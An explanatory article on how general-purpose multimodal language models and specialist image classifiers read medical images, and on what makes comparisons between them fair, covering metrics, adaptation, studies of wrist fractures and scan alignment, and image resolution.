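# Comparing general-purpose multimodal language models with specialist models on medical images: what makes the test fair

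## Two kinds of model and how each reads a medical image

A general-purpose multimodal language model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its makers did not build it for any one medical task, but it will answer questions about X-rays as well as everyday images such as restaurant bills. A specialist model performs one imaging task, such as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, or a few closely related ones. Most specialists are image classifiers, which output a score rather than text. Since 2023, researchers have often tested both kinds of model on the same medical images and reported which did better.

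People run these comparisons for different reasons. Hospitals have to choose a tool, and accuracy is only part of that choice. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tests ten general-purpose models on records from a South African public hospital and covers patient safety and cost as well as diagnosis. AI companies use medical images to support claims of general ability. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists scores on a medical exam with images beside scores for visual mathematics and document reading. Patients also upload their own scans to chatbots, so a chatbot's error rate matters even if no hospital would use it.

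### One radiograph through an image classifier

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a model that detects pneumonia in chest radiographs (X-ray images). The model is old by now, but many specialist models still follow the same steps.

A program first shrinks the radiograph to 224 × 224 pixels and adjusts its brightness values to the range the network expects. The image then passes through a convolutional neural network, which has 121 layers in CheXNet's case. A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as a hazy patch in the lower lung. Training sets the numbers in the filters by adjusting them slightly whenever the network's output disagrees with an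 image's label. CheXNet's training images came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal radiographs from 30,805 patients, with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports.

The last layer multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results into one number, $z$. A sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, then converts $z$ to a score between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 0.9, the score is 0.71.

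A score of 0.71 often does not mean a 71% chance of pneumonia. Pneumonia was rare in CheXNet's training set, so Rajpurkar and colleagues gave errors on pneumonia images more weight, in proportion to how rare those images were. If 2% of training images carry the label, an error on a pneumonia image counts 49 times as much as an error on any other image (0.98 against 0.02). A perfectly trained network would then give a score of 0.5 to an image whose true chance of pneumonia is 2%, and 0.84 to one whose true chance is 10%.

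Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. Our patient's 0.71 is positive at a threshold of 0.5 but negative at 0.8. There is no standard value. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) set theirs at 0.329 for a classifier of children's wrist fractures in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*.

A classifier for several findings has one such output per finding. A sample output in *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which describes an open library of chest X-ray models, includes 0.36 for atelectasis (partial lung collapse), 0.72 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 0.90 for infiltration. If its list of findings doesn't include a broken rib, the classifier can't report one.

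### The same radiograph through a general-purpose model

OpenAI has not made public how GPT processes an image. Prottasha and Rafi (2025), in *MedGemma vs GPT-4*, note that the company has disclosed neither the architecture nor the image encoder of GPT-4o, the model they tested. Models with downloadable weights are easier to examine, and Google's Gemma 3, a smaller relative of Gemini, is a convenient example.

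According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the radiograph becomes a square of 896 × 896 pixels and enters an image encoder, a network of about 400 million parameters that turns pictures into lists of numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the encoder cuts the square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, making a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches then reduces the grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 image tokens.

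A language model handles its input in units called tokens. A token is ordinarily a word or a piece of a word, represented as a long list of numbers. An image token is a list of the same length that represents a region of the picture, here a square of 56 × 56 pixels, plus some information about its surroundings, since the encoder mixes information between patches. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) showed with a model called LLaVA that multiplying the encoder's numbers by a learned matrix is enough to convert them into the form the language model uses. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes LLaVA's training in two stages. The part connecting the encoder to the language model first learns from captioned images while the other two stay fixed. The language model then learns, at least in part, from a large set of instructions and responses about images.

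The prompt comes next, and a question such as "Does this radiograph show pneumonia? Answer yes or no" adds perhaps fifteen text tokens to the 256 image tokens. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The result might be "Yes", a paragraph about an opacity in the right lower lung, or a statement that the model cannot give medical advice.

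A plain yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust. The model has one operating point, a single pair of sensitivity and specificity (defined below), which partly depends on the wording of the prompt. A rule or program called a parser must also turn the written answer into a label. For one of their models, Prottasha and Rafi matched the output text to the name of a disease class and counted a response that matched no class as an error.

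Newer models vary this design. Gemma 4 preserves an image's proportions more flexibly, has an adjustable limit of 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, and can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Its 12-billion-parameter version has no separate image encoder. Instead, a single matrix multiplication converts each patch of 48 × 48 pixels into input for the language model.

### Medical multimodal models

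Medical multimodal models fall between these two kinds. They are multimodal language models trained further on medical data, and they still take a prompt and answer in text.

The best-known example is MedGemma, which Google built from Gemma 3. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025), the developers first trained the image encoder on more than 33 million medical images paired with text, nearly all of them small patches of microscope slides. They then retrained the language model to work with the changed encoder, using a mix of medical images and general data, and finished with reinforcement learning on medical images and text.

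The extra medical training helped a lot on some tasks. When grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, a five-option task, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 14.4%, which is worse than guessing, while MedGemma of the same size scored 64.9%. Some of that gain surely comes from familiarity with the images, because MedGemma's training data included 199,258 retinal images from the same source as the test. Medically trained models also don't do better on every task. Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the updated small model scored higher than the far larger Gemini 3 Pro on the retinal task, 76.8% to 63.4%, but lower on skin conditions, 73.5% to 84.0%.

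### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

*Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Lin, Xu and Qin, 2025) sorts the training of medical vision-language models into pretraining, fine-tuning and prompt learning. How much help a model got with the tested task matters most when comparing models.

In a zero-shot test, the model gets instructions but no labelled examples of the task. In a few-shot test, the prompt also includes a few images with their correct labels. Neither test changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. *Evaluating GPT-4 with Vision on Detection of Radiological Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2024) used both settings on the same 100 radiographs, with two examples in the few-shot test.

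Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training on labelled examples of the task. Prottasha and Rafi fine-tuned MedGemma on 70% of the images in each of six disease datasets. They used LoRA, which reduces the computation needed by training small added matrices and leaving most of the original weights unchanged. They gave GPT-4o only a prompt with the class names. MedGemma averaged 80.37% on the test images and GPT-4o 69.56%. Because only MedGemma was fine-tuned for the task, the 11-point gap cannot be attributed to its medical background alone.

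A result labelled "zero-shot" can come from a model that has already trained on similar images. Google calls MedGemma's chest X-ray classification zero-shot, although the model had trained on 231,483 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR, a hospital collection. Some of the test images were different images from the same collection. Outsiders mostly do not know which medical images GPT, Gemini and Claude were trained on.

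### Measuring who did better

Every score below compares a model's answers with a reference label, the answer that the researchers take as correct. Imagine 100 patients, 80 with pneumonia and 20 without. A classifier at some fixed threshold gives these answers:

| | Classifier: "yes" | Classifier: "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| No pneumonia | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Now add a second model that answers "yes" to everything, without any regard to the image.

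| Measure | What it is | Classifier | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill patients with a "yes" | 60/80 = 75% | 80/80 = 100% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the illness with a "no" | 18/20 = 90% | 0/20 = 0% |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 78/100 = 78% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 82.5% | 50% |
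| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Correlation between answers and reference labels | 0.54 | 0 |

The useless model, which gives every image the same answer, scores higher on both accuracy and F1. F1 is common in this field. Rajpurkar and colleagues used it to rank CheXNet, at 0.435, above the average of four radiologists, at 0.387. Balanced accuracy reveals the problem because any constant answer gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, which averages to 50%.

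Accuracy also depends on the proportion of patients who are ill. If the same classifier is tested on 20 ill patients and 80 others, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, its accuracy rises to 87%, while the accuracy of always answering "yes" falls to 20%. Both balanced accuracies stay the same.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues found that LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical multimodal model, answered "yes" to every question they asked it about chest radiographs. On questions about whether a finding was present, its accuracy was 59.7% and its balanced accuracy was 50.0%.

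The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the first table. With TP and TN for the right "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN for the wrong ones,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

For the classifier, this is (60 × 18 − 2 × 20) divided by about 1,942, or 0.54. A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose answers have no relation to the labels scores 0. If a model gives every image the same answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is 0 by convention.

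All of these measures depend on the chosen threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The classifier above gives one point, at 75% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. Suppose a lower threshold finds 72 of the 80 ill patients and wrongly flags 6 of the other 20, which gives a second point at 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate. If straight lines connect the bottom-left corner, the two points and the top-right corner, the area under them is about 0.87.

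AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. CheXNet reached 0.768 for pneumonia and 0.937 for emphysema. Computing AUROC properly requires a graded score for every image, which a bare "yes" or "no" does not provide.

### The first image-reading GPT models

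Before late 2023, radiologists could use GPT only on text, for tasks such as answering exam questions or structuring reports. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was the first chance to test GPT on radiology images. Busch, Makowski and colleagues (2023) were among those who took that chance, in *From Text to Image*.

The earliest trials were mostly collections of cases. In *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), GPT-4V diagnosed some radiographs correctly but missed an obvious wrist fracture. On a chest CT, it put a lung nodule on the wrong side and made up the nodule's measurements. *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?* (2023) first tested basic skills, such as telling an MRI from a CT scan or naming the organ shown. *Multimodal ChatGPT for Medical Applications* (2023), a zero-shot test on radiology and pathology questions, concluded that nobody should rely on GPT-4V for diagnosis.

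*A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* (Nguyen, Bronson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,852 radiology cases. GPT-4V, working from images, included the right diagnosis in its list of candidates in 42.32% of cases, compared with 56.46% for GPT-4, working from text. The text usually described the imaging findings, so GPT-4 did not have to find them in the image, which may well be the harder step. The percentages are uncertain because a longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, and Nguyen and colleagues could not confirm the list length for 13 of the 28 studies. They also describe models that OpenAI has since replaced.

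## A trained classifier against a prompted model: which question is being asked

Haupt and colleagues built their classifier of children's wrist fractures, used above as an example of a threshold, to compare it with three general-purpose models. They selected 1,000 children from GRAZPEDWRI-DX, a public collection of wrist radiographs from a hospital in Graz, Austria. Half of the children had a fracture. All four models judged the same 2,298 radiographs of these children.

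The classifier was Inception v3, a convolutional network already trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs. Haupt and colleagues adapted it using about 18,000 radiographs from the other 5,091 patients in the collection. They trained it on the images from 70% of those patients and used the rest to monitor training and set the threshold.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were tested zero-shot. Each received one radiograph at a time, with a fixed instruction to indicate whether it showed a fracture and draw a box around any fracture. A child counted as positive if any of their radiographs did.

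| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (trained) | 74.8% | 89.4% | 82.1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 14.4% | 49.9% | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 70.0% | 49.5% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.2% | 69.0% | 54.6% | 0.10 |

GPT-4o has the highest sensitivity in the table because it answered "yes" for most children, including 427 of the 500 with a fracture and 428 of the 500 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "yes" less often, but also at nearly the same rate in both groups (145 and 150). Only Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "yes" more often for children with a fracture (201) than for those without (155).

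The type of fracture also made little difference to the general-purpose models, although a model whose answers depended on the visible break should find large breaks more often than small ones. Most of the fractures (79%) were buckle fractures, in which the surface of the bone bulges slightly, and these are easy to miss. The classifier found 72% of them, against 96% of the displaced or complete fractures. GPT-4o's sensitivity stayed near 85% for every type, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 24% of the displaced fractures, which is below its overall rate.

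The boxes were even worse. Haupt and colleagues scored them by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two identical boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an IoU of 0.33. The average IoU was 0.094 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.072 for GPT-4o and 0.022 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some boxes lay on growth plates, the strips of cartilage where a child's bones lengthen, which can look like cracks on a radiograph. The classifier drew no boxes, so the study has no specialist result to compare with these scores.

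Haupt and colleagues note that they tested one body part from one hospital, with one prompt and no few-shot examples, and left out children with casts, metal implants or uncertain labels. They deliberately chose a simple specialist model, Inception v3, so a stronger one might have widened the gap. The GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshots date from autumn 2024 and are now several generations old. By September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1. The scores in the table don't measure how those newer models would do on the same wrists.

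### The charge of unfairness

An obvious objection is that the classifier had an unfair advantage. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A fair test gives both models an equal chance to adapt to the task.
2. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled wrist radiographs, and the general-purpose models saw none.
3. So the test was unfair.

The objection applies to many other studies. For example, *Exploring AI's Potential in Papilledema Diagnosis to Support Dermatological Treatment Decisions* compares GPT-4o, which had no extra training, with a convolutional network trained to detect optic nerve swelling in retinal photographs.

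Even if the argument is sound, it casts doubt only on the accuracy gap of 28 to 33 percentage points between the classifier and the other models in the wrist result. It doesn't affect the finding that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than chance under these conditions, because random guessing requires no training.

The general-purpose models were given no training examples during the test, but what they saw in their original training is unknown. Haupt and colleagues don't say whether that training included radiographs. GRAZPEDWRI-DX is public, so some of its images could have been in the training data, although there is no sign in the scores that this helped.

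General-purpose models have an advantage too, because they learn from an enormous amount of text and images before anyone gives them a radiograph, while Inception v3 started with photographs of objects. It is unclear how to equalise this. MedGemma illustrates the problem well because its makers have disclosed more than most. Its image encoder trained on general data as well as the 33 million medical image-text pairs mentioned earlier. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* explains that the medical data had a weight of only 2% in the mixture, to preserve the encoder's general abilities. One could compare a wrist classifier's 18,000 radiographs with the 33 million pairs, with however many of those pairs show wrists, or with the whole mixture. These comparisons give very different answers about which model had more data. Outsiders can't count the training data for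 GPT, Gemini or Claude at all.

"Equal data" therefore has no clear meaning for these pairs of models. Giving both models the same labelled examples of the task is a clearly defined condition, and probably the most that can be done to equalise adaptation in a test.

**Does a fair test need equal adaptation?** Haupt and colleagues reply that their conclusions concern the models' "as-deployed behavior", not versions adapted to radiology. They wanted to measure the gap and learn how the general-purpose models failed, and did not expect the results to be close. This is a good reply for some purposes. A parent who uploads a child's X-ray to a chatbot gets the model as its maker supplies it, so testing a fine-tuned version would be less useful to that parent.

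The reply is weaker when the conclusion is about what this kind of model can do. Haupt and colleagues attribute the misplaced boxes to a structural limitation of current image encoders rather than to a lack of examples. That may be right, but a zero-shot test of three products can't establish it. Testing it would require giving the models examples or training and checking whether the boxes improved.

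They also argue that outsiders could not have adapted these models to radiographs on a large scale, because the weights are private and the fine-tuning services are limited. Small-scale fine-tuning was possible. *Estimating LVEF from ECG with GPT-4o Fine-Tuned Vision* describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI fine-tuned on 20 labelled images of heart tracings. In *Optimizing a Multimodal Large Language Model for Ultrasound-Based Thyroid Nodule Malignancy Classification*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's programming interface to fine-tune GPT-4o to tell cancerous thyroid lumps from harmless ones. They used 40 labelled ultrasound images for training and ten more for validation.

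On a test set of 80 images, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.704 with instructions alone, 0.791 after fine-tuning, and 0.866 when the fine-tuned model also had ten labelled examples in its prompt. With so few test images, the gain from fine-tuning alone could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the combined gain probably is not (p = 0.015). On a larger test of 1,000 images, the combined method reached only 0.689.

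Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the same 40 images for fine-tuning and the same ten examples, but it did not improve on any of their three test sets. Because the same opportunity to adapt can help one model a lot and another not at all, it is hard to predict what an equal test would have shown for the wrists. Forty images are also far fewer than the thousands that Inception v3 had.

### Four questions that a comparison can answer

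Much of the dispute goes away once the question is clear. A comparison between a trained specialist and a general-purpose model might be about any of these:

- how well each model performs as supplied
- how well each performs after equal adaptation
- how many labelled images a specialist needs to reach a given level
- how well each keeps its accuracy in a new setting.

A model can come out ahead on one of these and behind on another, so a single headline result is often misleading.

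**Performance as supplied.** The wrist study and *TongueBench* (Meng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) both belong in this category. *TongueBench* has newer models and states clearly what it compares. The task, from traditional Chinese medicine, is to label photographs of tongues with any of 22 signs, such as a yellow coating or cracks. *TongueBench* uses trained models to measure what a specialist can learn from the labelled images, and prompted models to measure what a general-purpose system can work out from instructions and definitions. On the same 270 images, the best trained model had an F1 score of 73.0%, pooled over all signs. The best general-purpose model scored 59.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.0%.

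The specialist models had trained on 2,154 photographs from the same collection. Participants had several photographs taken, and Meng and colleagues could not check whether photographs of the same person's tongue appeared in both the training and test sets. If they did, the trained models' scores are too high.

Even testing a model "as supplied" can mean different things. In *Benchmarking Gemini 1.5 Pro in Pediatric Emergency Radiology*, Benelli, Labianca and colleagues (2026) tested the same model that had found 40% of the wrist fractures in the study by Haupt and colleagues, and they report a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 87.1%. They used 182 radiographs of various bones in children's arms and legs, and asked Gemini's phone app about a photograph of each radiograph displayed on a monitor.

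Benelli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the mix of fractures, because over a third of theirs were displaced and most of the wrist fractures were subtle. Based on the reported figures, the mix doesn't seem to be the main reason. Gemini found all of their displaced fractures and 84.5% of the others, so its overall sensitivity would still have been about 88% if 79% of their fractures had been non-displaced. In the wrist study, it found only 56% of the displaced fractures.

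Their other explanations seem more promising. The person holding the phone centred the relevant part of the bone before taking the picture, and the task was a plain question in words, with no boxes to draw. But framing the picture well is part of the work, so the 90% is a result for Gemini 1.5 Pro together with that user and that app.

**Performance after equal adaptation.** For language models in general, researchers have proposed "train-before-test", which means giving every model the same training on a task before testing it, to cancel out any advantage from earlier training on similar tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that fine-tuning one model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce quite different scores, so the ranking may depend on which training data the researchers chose. In specialised fields, such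 as clinical decision-making, suitable training data also requires expensive work by experts.

The method of training matters too. *LLM is Not All You Need* (2026) compares a convolutional network trained for each task, Gemini 2.5 Flash used zero-shot, and a small Gemma 3 model fine-tuned with LoRA. Their accuracies were 82.8%, 58.9% and 54.5% respectively on skin cancer, and 48.1%, 48.8% and 36.9% on a respiratory task with several classes. Gemma 3 came last both times, behind even Gemini, which had no task training. The fine-tuning seems to have gone wrong, so these results probably don't show what Gemma 3 can learn. Reporting only the two trained models could therefore mislead readers, even though both were trained for the task.

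Adaptation can also be as light as choosing a new decision threshold. *Does Bigger Mean Better?* (2025) tests BiomedCLIP, a medical model that scores how well an image matches a written description and needs no training for a new task. On a set of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, BiomedCLIP had an F1 score of 0.775, against 0.880 for a trained convolutional network. The researchers then used labelled validation images to choose a better threshold for BiomedCLIP. Its F1 score rose to 0.884, roughly level with the network's, although its weights and its AUROC of 0.923 had not changed. In the wrist study, only the classifier had a threshold chosen on labelled images.

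Two clinics might want software to recognise cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. One has 20 labelled images and the other has 5,000. Each could use BiomedCLIP as it is or train a classifier on its labelled images.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, provide numbers that fit this case. They trained a convolutional network on different amounts of labelled data from PatchCamelyon, a public set of lymph node images. These are its average AUROCs over three training runs:

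| Labelled training images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 |
| 20 | 0.662 |
| 50 | 0.832 |
| 100 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 0.922 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 |

BiomedCLIP reaches an AUROC of about 0.84 on these images without using any labelled examples. A clinic with 20 labelled images should use it, and a clinic with 5,000 should train its own classifier. A paper correctly reporting that a specialist beat BiomedCLIP by 0.97 to 0.84 would lead the clinic with 20 images to the wrong decision.

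Xu and colleagues also give a formula for the point where the two draw level. Suppose the trained classifier's error, here 1 minus AUROC, falls with the number of labelled images $n$ as $\alpha n^{-\beta}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task. Suppose the ready-made model's error is fixed at $\delta$. Leaving aside any error that no amount of data would remove, the two are equal at

$$n^* = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

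The results for 100 and 5,000 images give $\alpha \approx 0.76$ and $\beta \approx 0.38$. BiomedCLIP's error is 0.16, so $n^*$ is about 60, which fits the table. If a better ready-made model came out with an AUROC of 0.95, its error would be 0.05 and $n^*$ would rise to about 1,300. Cutting the error to a little under a third would mean the specialist needed more than 20 times as many labels. A clinic with 500 labelled images would have been right to train its own classifier before the new model came out, but not afterwards.

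The number of labelled images a trained classifier needs to outperform a prompted model also varies by task. Xu and colleagues found that it was between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest radiographs with 15 possible labels. The prompted model, BiomedCLIP, had an AUROC of only about 0.62 on both tasks, which is a low score to beat. The chest task needed more images partly because the classifier had to learn many findings at once, some of them rare.

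A general-purpose model such as GPT can also use a few labelled images, through few-shot prompting. *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis* describes an experiment by Ono and colleagues on brain tissue from people with neurodegenerative diseases. GPT-4V's accuracy was about 40% zero-shot and about 90% with 20 examples. A convolutional network needed 100 labelled examples to do as well. The small clinic might therefore do best to put its 20 images in a prompt. This result is also a reason for caution about the wrist study, because a model with a poor zero-shot score may still be able to do the task.

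Specialist models trained on little data are easy to beat. In *Evaluating Cell Type Inference in Vision Language Models Under Varying Visual Context* (2025), GPT-4.1 with one-shot prompting classified blood cells much better than a convolutional network, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.893 against 0.615. The paper mentions the network's small training set as a possible reason.

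Even a specialist model trained on the wrist radiographs from Graz can be weak. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Class Pediatric Wrist Fracture Subtype Classification* used 940 of them to train and test networks that sort wrists into five classes, four of them types of fracture. The best network had a balanced accuracy of 37.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. Sorting fractures by type is harder than detecting them, so the smaller number of images is not the only reason for the low score.

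A specialist model that is excellent on last year's images may fail on next year's, because hospitals replace scanners, change how they display images and take on new kinds of patient. Collecting new labels to retrain it takes time. A general-purpose model might cope better because its training was so broad, but testing this requires images from outside the specialist model's training collection.

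### The image-alignment study

Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, address several of these questions in one set of experiments, with models as recent as September 2026. They tested whether a model could check the alignment of two medical images, rather than diagnose disease. Researchers often combine an MRI scan, which shows the brain's anatomy, with a PET scan, which shows where a radioactive tracer has gathered. Software aligns the two scans but sometimes gets it wrong, so a person usually checks the result.

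The researchers started with 52 pairs of scans from 29 people and confirmed by eye that each pair was aligned. They then made a misaligned copy of each pair by shifting the PET scan by 2.5 to 10 mm, rotating it by 3.5 to 10 degrees, or both. This produced 104 test cases, half of them aligned, so random guessing would score about 50%.

The models saw three slices through the brain. The "alpha-blend" version showed a half-transparent MRI over the PET scan, and the "contours" version showed only the outlines of brain structures from the MRI over it. The prompt described the picture and asked for one word, "aligned" or "misaligned". In the few-shot tests, it also included labelled examples from other people's scans. The table shows accuracy for some of the models, and "two examples" means one aligned and one misaligned.

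| Model | Release | Contours, zero-shot | Contours, two examples | Blend, zero-shot | Blend, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 57.7% | 63.5% | 67.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 50.0% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dec 2025 | 59.0% | 71.2% | 83.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sept 2026 | 68.3% | 74.0% | 70.2% | 81.7% |
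| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 52.9% | 56.7% | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 89.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | May 2026 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 52.9% |

With 104 cases, a score near 87% has a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The jump within OpenAI's models is far larger. Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol on contours in August 2026 would have found it no better than guessing, even though it did well on blended images. GPT-6 Astra, given two examples, scored 87.5% on the same contour images a month later. This is a different task from finding fractures, but it shows how quickly a result like the wrist study's can go out of date.

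Newer models and added examples did not always improve results. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on contours than the older GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash lost 23 points on blended images when given two examples, because it then classified most of the aligned pairs as misaligned. Its specificity fell from 79% to 23%, while its sensitivity rose only from 88% to 98%.

Models with similar accuracy can also make different errors. On contours without examples, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 differ in accuracy by a single case. GPT-6 Astra recognised every aligned pair but caught only 48% of the misaligned ones, mostly those with large shifts. Claude Fable 5.1 caught 79% of the misaligned pairs but also flagged 29% of the aligned pairs as misaligned.

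Artificial shifts may not resemble real mistakes, so Callaghan and colleagues also collected 30 cases in which alignment software had actually failed, along with 10 in which it had succeeded. A model that always answers "misaligned" would score 75% on these cases. GPT-6 Astra scored between 80% and 90%, depending on the presentation and examples. On contours with two examples, both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80%, but GPT-6 Astra accepted all 10 good alignments, for a balanced accuracy of about 87%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted only 2, for about 60%.

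To test how many labelled scans the specialist models needed, Callaghan and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, and MedGemma 1.5, which has 4 billion. They used the contour images, which were the harder kind for general-purpose models. The full training set had 2,143 scanning sessions from 1,006 people, none of whom were in the test. They repeated the training with different fractions of this set, starting at 1%.

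ResNet-18 did worse than the best general-purpose model only with 1% of the training set, or 21 sessions. MedGemma did worse with 2%, or 43 sessions. (Callaghan and colleagues call these "subjects", but the numbers match percentages of sessions.) With more data, both exceeded 98%.

The paper gives two different figures for the best general-purpose result on contours. The results table has 87.5%, from GPT-6 Astra with two examples, but the discussion gives 85.6%, the same model's score with three examples. The difference is two cases out of 104. It doesn't affect the comparison with 98%, but it could slightly change the training set size at which a specialist model matches the best general-purpose result.

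A program made the misaligned training images from aligned pairs, so labeling them took almost no work. Even a small clinic could probably collect a few dozen sessions, but it can't create new cancers or fractures this way. Callaghan and colleagues also had another 518 sessions for validation, far more than a clinic with 21 sessions could set aside.

Comparing the two fine-tuned models comes closest here to a test of equal adaptation, because both learned from the same scans. ResNet-18, though much smaller, needed less data than the other to catch up with GPT-6 Astra, and both fine-tuned models ended up nearly perfect. Nobody fine-tuned GPT-6 Astra on these scans, so its performance after equal adaptation is unknown.

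Callaghan and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on two kinds of image that they had not been trained on. One kind still used contours but paired two types of MRI scan instead of MRI with PET. Both models did reasonably well on these images, but their accuracy on them fell as the training set grew. Training on more MRI-PET images seems to have made the models more specialized in that combination.

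The other kind of image used the same MRI and PET scans but blended them instead of drawing contours. MedGemma, which was nearly perfect on contours, answered "aligned" for every blended image and scored 50%. ResNet-18 also did poorly, although it improved with more training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on blended images with no examples.

This is good evidence that the general-purpose model handles changes in how an image is presented better. The prompt helped by explaining what the blended picture showed. ResNet-18 cannot use such an explanation, so the ability to read text is a real advantage. But a laboratory that expected to use both presentations could have trained its specialist model on both.

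The evidence about new types of scan is less direct. Callaghan and colleagues tested the general-purpose models on pairs of MRI scans only in the blended version, where GPT-6 Astra scored 91.3% zero-shot and 96.3% with two examples, and tested the specialists on those pairs only with contours. Contours were harder for almost every general-purpose model, so these results don't show which kind of model does better on a new type of scan.

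## What counts as the same input

Researchers who compare two kinds of model usually report that both received the same images. That can mean any of four things:

- both got the same file
- both processed the same pixels, after each model's own software had prepared the file
- both got the same views or slices of each patient
- both got the same accompanying information, such as the patient's age or the reason for the scan.

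In the wrist study, Haupt and colleagues sent the original files to the three general-purpose models at full resolution, while the classifier worked on copies of the same files shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels.

### Resolution

The provider's software may shrink a full-resolution image before a general-purpose model processes it. According to OpenAI's guide to image inputs, the software for GPT-4o first fits the image into a square of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, then shrinks it until the shorter side is 768 pixels. This reduces a radiograph 2,000 pixels wide and 2,500 high to 1,638 × 2,048, and then to 768 × 960.

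Claude's software covers the picture with patches of 28 × 28 pixels and shrinks it until the number of patches and the longer side are both within a limit. Anthropic's *Vision* guide puts the limits at 1,568 patches and 1,568 pixels for older models, and at 4,784 patches and 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later. Under the current rules, the same radiograph ends up at these sizes:

| Model | Size after processing |
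|---|---|
| Inception v3, as in the wrist study | 299 × 299 |
| GPT-4o | 768 × 960 |
| Claude, before version 4.7 | 980 × 1,225 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" setting | 1,408 × 1,760 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,725 × 2,156 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 2,000 × 2,500 |

Google's *Media resolution* guide gives the budget for each image in tokens instead of pixels. Gemini 3 and 4 use about 1,120 tokens by default, and users can choose settings from 280 to 2,240.

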